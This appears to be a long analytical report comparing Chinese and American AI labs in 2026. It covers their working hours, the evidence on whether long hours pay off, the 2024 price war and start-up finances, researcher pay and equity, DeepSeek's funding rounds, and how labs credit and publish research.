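Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's staff generally don't work overtime, though the Chinese wording in iFeng's selection is slightly weaker, closer to "don't work much overtime". He said this was because research needs a relaxed environment and can't be done under too much pressure, and because DeepSeek is very focused and leaves many of its products incomplete.

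The second reason probably explains more. Liang said elsewhere in the meeting that DeepSeek needed only a few people to maintain the service through which developers buy access to its models, and that it had no sales or customer support staff. A lab that does this little for its customers has fewer reasons to keep people late. DeepSeek's customers get unfinished products as a result, and the company may find the policy harder to sustain as it expands and builds agents for outside users.

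Other accounts support Liang. BGR summarised a report from February 2025 that described eight-hour days at DeepSeek. Around March 2026, two months before Liang met the investors, LabIndex wrote that most employees left between 6 and 7 p.m., and that the company didn't track attendance or set explicit deadlines. It also said Liang thinks people can do high-quality work for at most six to eight hours a day, and that tired people waste scarce chips through bad decisions.

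No DeepSeek insider is known to have contradicted him in public. This is limited evidence, because few people have left, and those who did joined other companies in a small industry and may still have ties to their old colleagues. The accounts also describe when people leave the office, so staff may still work from home at night. But the accounts appeared over more than a year and agree with each other, so most DeepSeek staff probably do work shorter office hours than is usual in Chinese tech.

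### Hours at the other Chinese labs

LabIndex reports that engineers at ByteDance, Google, OpenAI and xAI work 70 to 80 hours a week, but gives no evidence. Zhang Chi's account on the Into Asia podcast suggests a much lower figure for ByteDance's Seed maths team. Its eleven-hour days come to about 55 hours over five days, including the midday break and dinner, though Zhang didn't say how many days a week the team worked. Some people on the pretraining and post-training teams, where the pressure was greater, may reach 70 hours.

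ByteDance's official hours are a poor guide to when its staff work. In November 2021 the company set standard hours of 10 a.m. to 7 p.m., five days a week, and required approval for overtime. Zhang's colleagues usually stayed two hours later, but because they started late and took a long break, they may not have worked more hours than the official schedule required. The free dinners and late rides home make staying late easy and normal, so nobody has to order it.

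Overtime caused by pressure from reviews is hard to classify as compulsory or voluntary. An employee who knows that a committee will compare the team's benchmark scores with its rivals' may work late every night without being asked.

Public accounts of Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax seldom give working hours. The stories that circulate are about exciting moments, such as the night's work on Attention Residuals or the 3 a.m. finishes in Tang Jie's laboratory. Nobody seems to have forced the researchers to stay. They were young, interested in the problem, and had a chance to become authors of well-known papers. But an intern who wants a permanent job also has reason to be seen at a desk late at night, and a visitor couldn't easily tell whether someone was staying out of interest or to be seen.

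White and Xu came away from the 2026 tour with conflicting impressions, which don't establish how long lab staff usually work. Hours presumably rise before a release, so a single visit can't show whether a team's hours at the time are typical.

The best comparison of working hours in China and the United States predates the AI boom. A 2020 study in IEEE Software looked at when developers at Chinese and American companies saved code changes on GitHub, and found that the Chinese companies were more likely to have long working hours. It covered software companies in general, so it supports Chinese tech's reputation for long hours but isn't evidence about today's frontier labs.

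### 996 in Silicon Valley and Europe

By 2025 some Western investors and founders were recommending the 996 schedule, which Chinese programmers had protested against. Royle reports that Harry Stebbings, founder of the venture capital fund 20VC, wrote that winning now required working seven days a week. Stebbings wanted European founders to match Silicon Valley. Martin Mignot, a partner at Index Ventures, called 996 the new standard for start-ups. Investors have an interest in long hours because they share in a start-up's success without working those hours themselves. Some European founders replied that such hours would drive good people away and that raising money was the bigger problem.

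The European Union limits the average week to 48 hours including overtime, almost the same as the Chinese maximum. Some member countries let individuals opt out, as does Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The United States has no general limit for adults, so companies there can openly ask for hours that would be illegal in China. California also exempts many well-paid software engineers from overtime pay requirements.

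Some American start-ups expect similar hours. Wired reported in July 2025 that Rilla, a New York start-up whose software analyses sales conversations, warned applicants not to join unless they were excited about working roughly 70 hours a week in person. Scott Wu, the chief executive of Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, told staff at a newly acquired company to expect six days in the office and more than 80 hours a week, and offered buyouts to those who didn't want to stay. The Next Web reports that some AI start-ups have written 996 into employment contracts. None of these companies is a frontier lab, and a start-up that advertises 70-hour weeks is partly trying to attract applicants who want to work that much.

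The leading American labs are more like ByteDance, with long hours that rarely appear in a contract. In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told people working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity. A 996 week is also 60 hours after subtracting two hours of daily breaks. In June, Wired reported that OpenAI would largely close for a week so that staff who had been working 80 hours a week could recover. In October, the Wall Street Journal quoted researchers at several labs who said they worked 80 to 100 hours a week.

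Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, gives the most specific account. In the seven weeks before Codex launched, French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights, woke at 5:30 with a newborn, was back in the office at seven, and worked most weekends. French-Owen called it the hardest stretch in nearly a decade, so these hours can't have been normal, even for a former start-up founder.

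Very high self-reported hours deserve some doubt. A 2011 study in the Monthly Labor Review compared people's estimates of their working week with their time diaries. Americans who said they worked 75 hours or more had overestimated by about 25 hours. AI researchers may estimate their hours more accurately, or may really work more than most people. But a researcher who reports 80 hours could be counting dinner at the office and an evening spent half-watching a training run, just as a 996 schedule includes lunch and a nap.

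Spending data avoids this problem but is less direct. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, found that San Francisco businesses spent more on restaurants and food delivery on Saturdays in 2025 than in earlier years. This fits the reports of weekend work, but more generous meal policies could also explain it, and the data covers many kinds of businesses besides AI labs.

The longest credible hours for frontier researchers come from American accounts, and the shortest from DeepSeek. This suggests that the usual contrast between hard-working Chinese labs and comfortable Western ones is out of date. The evidence is uneven, though, because American staff talk to reporters more freely, and Chinese companies have had a legal reason since 2021 to avoid boasting about 996.

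### Whether longer hours produce more research

Brin gave no evidence for 60 hours a week, and Liang gave none for six to eight hours a day. Nobody has published a study that measures hours and results inside a frontier lab, so the available research comes from other kinds of work.

John Pencavel, a Stanford economist, reanalysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. After that, each extra hour added less, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. Working a week without a rest day also reduced output. Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann found a milder effect at a Dutch call centre, where the mostly part-time staff took slightly longer per call when they worked more hours.

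If researchers were like munitions workers, a lab would gain from going beyond 40 hours a week but would gain very little beyond the high fifties. That is a reasonable guess for tasks like cleaning data or checking examples, which take steady attention and go more slowly and with more mistakes when people are tired. Choosing experiments is different, because one good idea can be worth months of routine work and a bad one can tie up thousands of chips. Liang's point about tired decisions applies mostly to these choices.

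Sleep research offers him some support. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks did as badly on some mental tests as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, and mostly didn't realize how much worse they had become. A 996 schedule leaves enough time for a full night's sleep, but a 100-hour week probably doesn't.

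DeepSeek's record doesn't settle whether long hours help AI labs. Its admirers can cite R1 as proof that a lab can succeed without overtime, but LabIndex noted in early 2026 that DeepSeek had updated its models less often since the start of 2025 than Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, which had concentrated on coding and agents. Shorter hours might have slowed DeepSeek down, but so might its limited supply of chips, its wider research interests, or Liang's refusal to chase products.

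Training runs make hours even harder to interpret. Suppose an experiment needs ten hours of a researcher's work followed by 30 hours on the chips. Someone who works eight hours a day finishes the preparation in 1.25 days and waits another 1.25 days for the result, so one cycle takes 2.5 days. Working ten hours a day shortens the cycle to 2.25 days, so 25% more work yields only 11% more experiments. With plenty of chips, the researcher could prepare the next experiment while waiting, and the extra hours would be more useful. Long hours should therefore help most at the labs with the most compute, which are mostly American. Chinese labs, with fewer chips, have more to gain from choosing experiments carefully.

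Chip scarcity is also a reason for people to work at night. At the rates Luo Fuli showed for Xiaomi's two training runs, a failure that nobody noticed for six hours overnight would waste about $185,000. Someone has to be available to restart the job, but a few people on a rota can do that without the whole team staying in the office until 9 p.m.

AI agents are also starting to take over the job of monitoring training runs overnight. Zhang Chi told Into Asia that one student at Peking University has an agent supervise model training. If a run stalls, the agent stops it, looks for the bug and restarts it. The group has discussed having an agent check its runs about every half hour so that everyone can sleep.

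## Funding, price cuts and pay at the start-ups

Chips and salaries cost money every month, whatever hours people work. Without a parent company's profits to draw on, managers at the AI tigers have to watch the runway, the number of months until the cash runs out. If a company has cash $C$, spends $F$ a month on research and staff, and sells $q$ tokens a month at a price $p$ that each cost $c$ to produce, its runway is

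$$T = \frac{C}{F - q\,(p - c)}$$

A price cut shrinks the margin $p - c$. If the price falls below cost, each new customer makes the company run out of money sooner. The company can then raise more money, sell something with a better margin, or reduce $F$ by employing fewer people or doing fewer training runs.

### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek set off the price cuts in May 2024 by pricing its V2 model at about a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Its competitors responded within days. The prices below are in yuan per million tokens.

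| May 2024 | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | V2 at 1 for input and 2 for output |
| 11 | Zhipu | An entry-level model, from 5 to 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance | Doubao's main model at 0.8 for input |
| 21 | Alibaba | Qwen-Long input, from 20 to 0.5 |
| 21 | Baidu | Two smaller models free |
| 22 | Tencent | Its smallest Hunyuan model free |

Liang Wenfeng told Waves that July that DeepSeek had priced V2 a little above cost and hadn't meant to start a price war. He said ByteDance was the first to match that price with a flagship model, which pushed the other large companies to follow. Liang thought they were selling at a loss, because their models cost more to run than his.

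Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance had a reason to accept losses on their models. They all sell cloud computing, and a customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent servers and storage. The start-ups known as the AI tigers had no other products to sell. Kai-Fu Lee said 01.AI wouldn't match the cuts and that both sides would lose the price war.

Zhipu's accounts show how much the price cuts cost the company. It is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* also covers 2024. That year Zhipu earned 48.5 million yuan (about $7 million) from its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models, and made a gross profit of only 1.6 million yuan on it. It spent 2.2 billion yuan on research. If Zhipu had doubled its API prices and kept every customer, the extra revenue would have covered only 2% of the year's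 loss.

The price cuts therefore did little to shorten Zhipu's runway directly. They probably did more harm by making investors doubt that a Chinese start-up could earn back the cost of a large model.

The price cuts also made other work more attractive. In 2024 Zhipu got 84.5% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, at a gross margin of 66%, compared with 3% for its API. Installation takes engineers' time, and its margin fell to 49% in 2025 because, the company said, it had put more people and resources into delivery. Wu and colleagues found that some of Zhipu's job postings named government institutions and state-owned enterprises as target clients.

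### What each tiger did

01.AI was the first to give up training the largest models. Lee confirmed the decision in January 2025, and the company's pretraining team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. 01.AI then sold applications that could run on other companies' models. Baichuan turned to medicine, cut the team that sold to banks, and lost several co-founders. It still releases medical models but no longer competes to build the best general model.

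StepFun kept training large models and looked for customers among phone and car makers. Moonshot spent heavily in 2024 on advertising its Kimi chatbot. After DeepSeek's R1 became famous without advertising, Moonshot cut that spending and concentrated again on its models.

MiniMax earned money from consumer products, mainly the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. Wu and colleagues put these at about 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025, and found that 73% of its 2025 revenue came from abroad, where the price war mattered less. It still lost $465 million in 2024 on revenue of $30.5 million, according to TMTPost (2025).

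Zhipu raised money from city governments, including those of Hangzhou and Chengdu, and kept training models. Its losses grew from 144 million yuan in 2022 to almost 3 billion in 2024, according to the brokerage uSMART. Part of such losses is an accounting effect. Investors in a private start-up usually hold shares with special rights, which the company records as a debt that grows when its valuation rises. Zhipu and MiniMax therefore also publish an adjusted loss that excludes this effect and the cost of staff shares.

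### The stock market

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. Zhipu sold 37.4 million shares at HK$116.20 and raised over HK$4.3 billion (about $560 million), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Its adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was about 330 million yuan a month, and at that rate the money would have lasted less than a year.

Zhipu's share price then rose steeply, peaking at HK$2,980 on 22 June according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). The higher price let Zhipu raise roughly HK$31.4 billion in July, seven times as much as in January, by selling about half as many new shares. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reported that it planned to spend the money on research and development, among other things, which would give its researchers more chips. At the earlier rate of loss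 the money would last nearly seven years, though Zhipu will surely spend it faster than that.

Zhipu's API revenue in the first half of 2026 was 825 million yuan, 28 times that of a year earlier (Li, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). Programmers and their coding agents used far more tokens, and a shortage of computing power let Zhipu raise prices. Its adjusted loss still grew from 1.75 to 1.96 billion yuan, because research spending rose by much more than gross profit.

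A listed company also has to publish information that a private start-up can hide. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) discloses that Alibaba, which has close ties to MiniMax, bought about $500,000 of MiniMax's API services in the first half of the year. MiniMax asks independent shareholders to approve a much higher limit on such transactions. Shares with ten votes each help MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, keep control of the company.

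Shareholders can still hurt a company by selling. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Zhipu's shares fell 40% in two days, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). By the end of August they were at HK$1,195, a quarter below the price investors had paid in July. MiniMax has a more specific reason to care about its share price over the next year. In July it issued HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds due in 2027, and if its shares do badly, the bondholders will want cash instead of shares.

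### Pay and poaching

The tigers spend most of their money on computing power, but in late 2025 their staff also became much more expensive. One large technology company offered core engineers at the model start-ups three times their salaries, and the start-ups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year to keep them, ChinaTechNews reports. By late 2026, core specialists at DeepSeek and Moonshot commonly earned as much as those at Seed. Recruiters said an offer to a senior DeepSeek researcher had to be at least 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) to be competitive.

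The same recruiters said that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy pretraining. Having fewer employers has not necessarily lowered pay, because the remaining companies all want the same people, top graduates who joined a leading lab straight from university and saw a whole project through under commercial pressure. The labs train their own beginners, and so produce the staff that competitors try to hire.

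The best-documented American offers are from 2025, when Meta was building a new AI group. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years. That averages over $60 million a year, more than 20 times the 20 million yuan that recruiters mentioned and over four times the disputed figure for Guo Daya at ByteDance. Meta's managers said that only a few people got offers of that size.

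The gap is narrower for ordinary staff. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A sought-after Chinese specialist in 2026 therefore earned roughly what the average OpenAI employee received in stock alone the year before.

Paying a hundred people 10 million yuan each would cost a billion yuan a year, nearly a third of what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. Few start-ups could pay all of that in cash.

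### How staff equity works

Start-ups make up much of the difference with options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Staff usually earn the right to use their options over about four years, and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave.

At a listed company, everyone can see what the shares are worth. Ten thousand Zhipu shares were worth HK$1.2 million at the listing, almost HK$30 million at the June peak and HK$12 million at the end of August. Staff who already owned shares probably couldn't sell at the peak, because Chinese company law bars them from transferring those shares for a year after the listing. Options are worth much less to people who join later, because Hong Kong's rules require an exercise price no lower than the market price on the day of the grant. Exercising an option granted in late June would have made no money in August.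 A company can avoid this by giving new staff shares outright. Otherwise two researchers doing the same work may differ hugely in wealth because one arrived six months earlier.

At a private start-up such as Moonshot, the latest funding round sets the share price, and staff can normally sell only when the company offers to buy. In a late-2025 letter to staff published by Chinese media, Yang Zhilin promised to double average incentive pay in 2026 and buy back more options. Moonshot's valuation then rose from $4.3 billion to $35 billion within about seven months, according to Chinese reports, so anyone who had sold early missed out on the gain. Staff who expect another rise have a strong reason to stay, as long as investors keep paying more.

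Until June 2026, DeepSeek's staff had no market price or funding round to show what their shares were worth, so a researcher weighing an offer from ByteDance had to compare it with shares that had no outside valuation.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek seems to have planned a small funding round at first. In April the figure under discussion was at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Selling about 3% of the company would have put a price on the staff's shares without raising much money. By June the round had grown to 50 billion yuan. One source quoted in Jiang's (2026) *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* said the round valued DeepSeek at 400 billion yuan, or $59.2 billion. The investor database Sacra cites a July filing that implies a valuation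 of $51.8 billion.

According to Momentum Asia's *How DeepSeek raised its 50 billion yuan round*, Liang ranked a stable team above money and resources, and it was the one point on which he couldn't compromise. His conditions were that investors must not poach DeepSeek's staff, let other AI companies they had invested in do so, or encourage staff to leave and found companies.

This mattered because Tencent was the largest outside investor, and Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first model, had moved there, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. Nobody has published the contracts, so it isn't clear what would happen to an investor who broke the conditions. The conditions also don't bind ByteDance or Alibaba, which are not among the reported investors.

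The round also protected the team from investor pressure. Most investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. Only the state's AI fund invested directly and can vote. Investors who want revenue quickly therefore have little power to make Liang change what researchers do.

iFeng quotes Liang as saying that many of DeepSeek's decisions serve the team's stability. He said he avoids making enemies of other companies, large or small, partly because this also makes DeepSeek's own surroundings better. He described staff cheering in a company chat group when DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter. Low prices and open models, in his view, give employees a sense of achievement that holds them together. That is cheaper than matching a rival's salary, though investors might have preferred higher prices.

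Keeping staff can't be the only reason for the round, since 50 billion yuan would let DeepSeek pay 300 people 20 million yuan each for more than eight years. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising, which suggests that much of the money is for computing power. More computing power would also help DeepSeek keep staff, since researchers also leave when they can't get chips.

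DeepSeek resumed its second round in August after pausing it in July, according to Zhang's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (2026). The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Excluding the new money, the valuation was 510 billion yuan, so a share from the first round had gained between 28% and 45% in a few months, depending on which June valuation is right.

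Recruiters' accounts in November of a stable team at DeepSeek are encouraging for Liang, but five months is a short test.

### Whether pressure made the start-ups efficient

DeepSeek's V2, the best example of an efficient model from a Chinese start-up, was cheap to run before the price war began, and its low price set the war off. DeepSeek also had no outside investors to worry about at the time. So neither the price war nor investor pressure explains V2's efficiency, though admirers of the start-ups often say that hardship taught the companies to be efficient.

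Scarce chips are a better explanation. Liang told investors that when computing power is limited, a more efficient design lets a lab train a larger model, whereas a big company can add resources. Zhipu made its largest reported savings in 2026, while its prices were rising and computing power was short. It says the cost of producing a token fell by about 80% from the start of the year and its average API price doubled. If both changes had applied throughout the half-year, the API's gross margin would have been around 90%, but it was 24.6%. Either most of the change came late in the period or the figures cover different products.

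According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its M2.5 model can run continuously for a dollar an hour, so that $10,000 keeps four agents going for a year. At that price, $10,000 buys 10,000 hours, or about 14 months for one agent. Running four agents for a year on $10,000 would require a price of about 29 cents an hour.

Low prices are weak evidence of low costs, because Chinese companies accept thin margins to win users. In July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to Gordon. The four companies' costs probably differ much less than their prices do.

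Financial pressure may also have removed the less efficient start-ups without making any particular one more efficient. 01.AI and Baichuan stopped training the largest models when they couldn't justify the expense, and the companies that people now praise for efficiency are the ones that survived.

### Whether it drove them to short-term work

Some start-ups clearly thought short term in 2024 and early 2025. 01.AI gave up research on large models for applications it could sell, and Zhipu's income depended on installation work. But the start-ups' narrower range of research isn't in itself a sign of short-term thinking. Moonshot delayed K3 for an untested design, and Zhipu had set up a unit called X-Lab to explore new kinds of model.

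Zhipu's accounts since the listing don't show a retreat from research either. In the first half of 2026 its research spending rose by 34%, while it spent 15% less on sales and marketing. Some of this research is certainly short-term. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu improved it with more reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, which is what its customers pay for. But Zhipu is also training a new base model, which is a much slower and riskier investment.

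A rich parent company's money doesn't protect long-term work by itself. At ByteDance's Seed, product work took over when the maths team's main project ended. The tigers that stopped training large models stopped when investors were hesitant, and the survivors became more ambitious again once money was easy to raise. So investors' moods explain more of the change than any lasting preference for quick results among Chinese founders.

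DeepSeek may soon face the same pressure. Liang told its investors that the first few dozen employees had never thought about a stock market listing and wouldn't have joined if they had. In July The Information reported that the company was planning to list in Shanghai in 2027. Companies listed there have to publish their results every quarter.

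## Publication and credit for individual researchers

Researchers keep the credit for their published papers when they change employers, whereas shares tie them to one company. Letting researchers publish is therefore a cheap way to reward them, but it also makes it easier for them to leave. Labs differ considerably in how much they let researchers publish.

### What a paper is worth

Doctoral students need papers most. In 2019 Tsinghua dropped its university-wide rule that doctoral candidates must publish before graduating and left the decision to departments, but a graduate with no papers is still at a disadvantage. DeepSeek, for instance, requires applicants for its coding-agent research job to have a paper at a top conference. In the US a paper can also help a foreign researcher stay in the country. Applicants for the O-1 visa, which is for people of "extraordinary ability", normally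 need three of eight kinds of evidence, and one of the eight is authorship of scholarly articles.

Researchers rarely seem to earn money directly from papers. Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for articles in prestigious journals until the government told them to stop in 2020. Zhang Chi's account suggests that performance reviews at ByteDance's Seed depend more on benchmark scores than on papers. A well-known paper probably raises its author's pay mainly by prompting an offer from another company.

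A paper can also make someone famous. Lambert argues in Interconnects that China has no equivalent of the big American podcasts, such as Dwarkesh Patel's and Lex Fridman's, that turn scientists into stars. But LatePost has made Su Jianlin, Luo Fuli and Yao Shunyu well known in the Chinese industry, so Lambert may mainly be describing who is famous among English speakers.

Publishing attracts applicants, and outsiders find mistakes or improve the method for free. Competitors also benefit, sometimes quickly. According to Zhou, Su got the idea for Attention Residuals from DeepSeek's paper on mHC, a method for controlling how information passes between layers. DeepSeek published the paper at the end of 2025, and by the following July Moonshot had a flagship model that used Su's idea. Moonshot published its method too, so DeepSeek could learn from it.

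### Technical reports and their author lists

Chinese labs describe their main models mostly in technical reports. When a team releases a model, it writes a report on the architecture, training and test results and posts it online without outside review. The report usually ends with a list of everyone who worked on the model.

The table gives the number of names on four such lists. Two are DeepSeek's, for V4 and for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The third is for Moonshot's Kimi-VL, a model that handles images, and is taken from the bibliography of an unrelated paper, *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025). The fourth is from Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

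| Model | Names | Alphabetical by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | 270 in research and engineering, 48 in business and compliance | First name |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 465 in research and engineering, 126 in business and compliance | First name |
| Kimi-VL (2025) | 91 | First name |
| Qwen3-VL (November 2025) | 64 core contributors, 45 contributors | Surname |

A place on DeepSeek's or Moonshot's contributor list shows only that someone took part. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is 152nd of the 270 researchers and engineers listed for V4, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is 87th of the 91 people on Moonshot's list. The lists don't distinguish people who cleaned data from people who designed the architecture. A full name may not identify a person either, since the V4.1-Flash list has three pairs of researchers whose names look identical in Latin letters.

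DeepSeek credits people who have left the team and marks their names with a star. The ten people starred on the V4 list don't appear on the V4.1-Flash list, which has stars next to nine others. Seven of those nine were on the V4 list as current staff. The other two weren't on it, so they probably joined and left within months, as interns often do. By this count, DeepSeek lost seven of 260 people in about five months, which supports the recruiters who called its staff stable. The true number is probably a little higher, because a few other names disappear between the two lists without a star.

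Some authors are hard to trace. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* that some of the listed names are aliases that staff use inside ByteDance. Three people on the V4.1-Flash author list have only an initial for a surname. An alias makes it harder for recruiters to find someone, but it also means that person gets less public credit for the paper.

Alibaba's Qwen team does rank people, but the way it orders names changes from report to report. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 60 core contributors alphabetically by first name. The core list in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) isn't alphabetical. It puts Xu Jin first, Zhou Jingren, the head of the lab, second to last, and Lin Junyang last. Academic papers usually reserve the last place for the senior person who directed the work, so Lin's position was an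 honour. Lin and Yu Bowen left in March 2026, and neither is among the 38 core contributors in the Qwen3.5-Omni report published that April (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They may have had little to do with that model, or they may have lost the credit by leaving.

Other companies credit contributors differently. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) marks two project leaders and lists StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, among five "sponsors". Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts names by first name in reverse alphabetical order. Zhipu's report on GLM-5 begins with Zeng Aohan, who had argued for concentrating on coding in early 2025. Like some Chinese reports, Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) has a long alphabetical list. It is ordered by surname, and DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis,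 appears in his alphabetical place.

Researchers can also get credit in technical reports for work that conference reviewers, who tend to look for new methods, might well reject. DeepSeek writes in the report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that it introduced no new post-training algorithms, and that better practice tasks and environments account for essentially all the gains it observed at that stage.

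### Methods papers and personal blogs

A researcher who wants credit for a particular idea does better with a methods paper, in which a small group tests the idea, writes it up and lists the main contributor first. The mHC paper has 20 authors, with Xie Zhenda first and Liang last, according to the bibliography of Xu and colleagues' report on V4. Xie is one of 270 people on the V4 list. At Moonshot, Zhang Yu was first author on Kimi Linear, a paper on efficient architectures, before becoming one of three joint first authors on *Attention Residuals*.

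Su has also published mathematical derivations and research on models for years on his personal blog, Science Space. His memoir of the Attention Residuals work includes the failed attempts and the training team's refusal, which companies usually leave out of papers. The blog belongs to him rather than Moonshot, so his readers can follow him if he changes jobs.

Western researchers have similar channels. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026) points out in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* that Alpöge announced the result without a preprint, and that the post had over 39 million views by 27 July. Few papers reach so many people, but Anthropic also had good reason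 to welcome a post about its own model.

### Students, universities and conferences

Doctoral students on long internships write many of the methods papers, which the company and the university then publish together. Kevin Xu's favourite recent example in Interconnected is a paper by Moonshot and Tsinghua about running prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt, as a separate service. The arrangement depends on permission to publish, because a student who spent two years on secret work would have little to put in a thesis. This need to publish may be another reason OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer doctoral students such internships.

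Labs told Xu that conferences were too slow to be useful as a source of ideas. NeurIPS usually takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. Su and his colleagues put Attention Residuals online in March. If they had saved it for NeurIPS, they would have presented it about five months after Moonshot released K3, which uses the method.

Conference acceptance still matters as a credential. Companies that find conferences too slow still use conference papers to sort applicants, and students want the acceptance even when everyone in the field has already read the preprint. Native Sparse Attention, the DeepSeek paper by the intern Yuan Jingyang, won its award at ACL about five months after it appeared online. Yuan is on DeepSeek's September 2026 list without a star, so he apparently hasn't left. The credential may lose some of its value, because students told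 Lambert that many of their peers who had once considered academic careers now plan to stay in industry.

### Yao's proposal at Hunyuan

An unnamed member of Tencent's Hunyuan team told LatePost that Yao Shunyu had once proposed publishing no technical reports until Hunyuan was number one in the world, not only in China. The proposal may never have become a rule.

Not publishing makes some sense for Tencent, since a report on a fifth-place model mostly draws attention to its ranking and helps competitors. But it could hurt researchers' careers. Yao is already known for ReAct, which he published as a doctoral student, while a graduate who joined Hunyuan and left after two years might have no public work to show for that time.

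If there is a rule, it doesn't cover every Tencent model. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (Yin, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a speech recognition model, names 63 people and gives email addresses for the three project leaders. Yao had taken charge of Hunyuan's work on images and sound in July, so the report may have come from his own department, though he isn't on the list.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish

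OpenAI has done roughly the reverse of what Yao proposed, publishing its methods before it took the lead and withholding them afterward. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and the mix of training data, and described what each of the 31 authors did. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. The report still has long credits naming the people who led particular parts of the work.

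Anthropic has never published the size or architecture of its Claude models. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It publishes a great deal on safety and on how models work inside, so researchers in those fields can still build a public record. DeepSeek gives V4.1-Flash's number of layers, the learning rate at each stage of pretraining and the number of tokens used (45 trillion). None of the three Western labs publishes this kind of detail about its flagship models.

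Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. It introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The Financial Times reported the changes in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one of them said, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in 2017.

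DeepMind also held back papers that showed Google's models doing worse than others, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Protecting trade secrets can't easily explain either decision. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

Some analysts think DeepMind lost staff because of the rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers using public information. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, which publishes less about its training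 methods, and Anthropic hired 22 people for every one it lost in 2025. People who mainly wanted to publish would have gone elsewhere. Staff also told Nolan about rivals' large offers and about pressure to work on Google's products, which seem more likely reasons for leaving.

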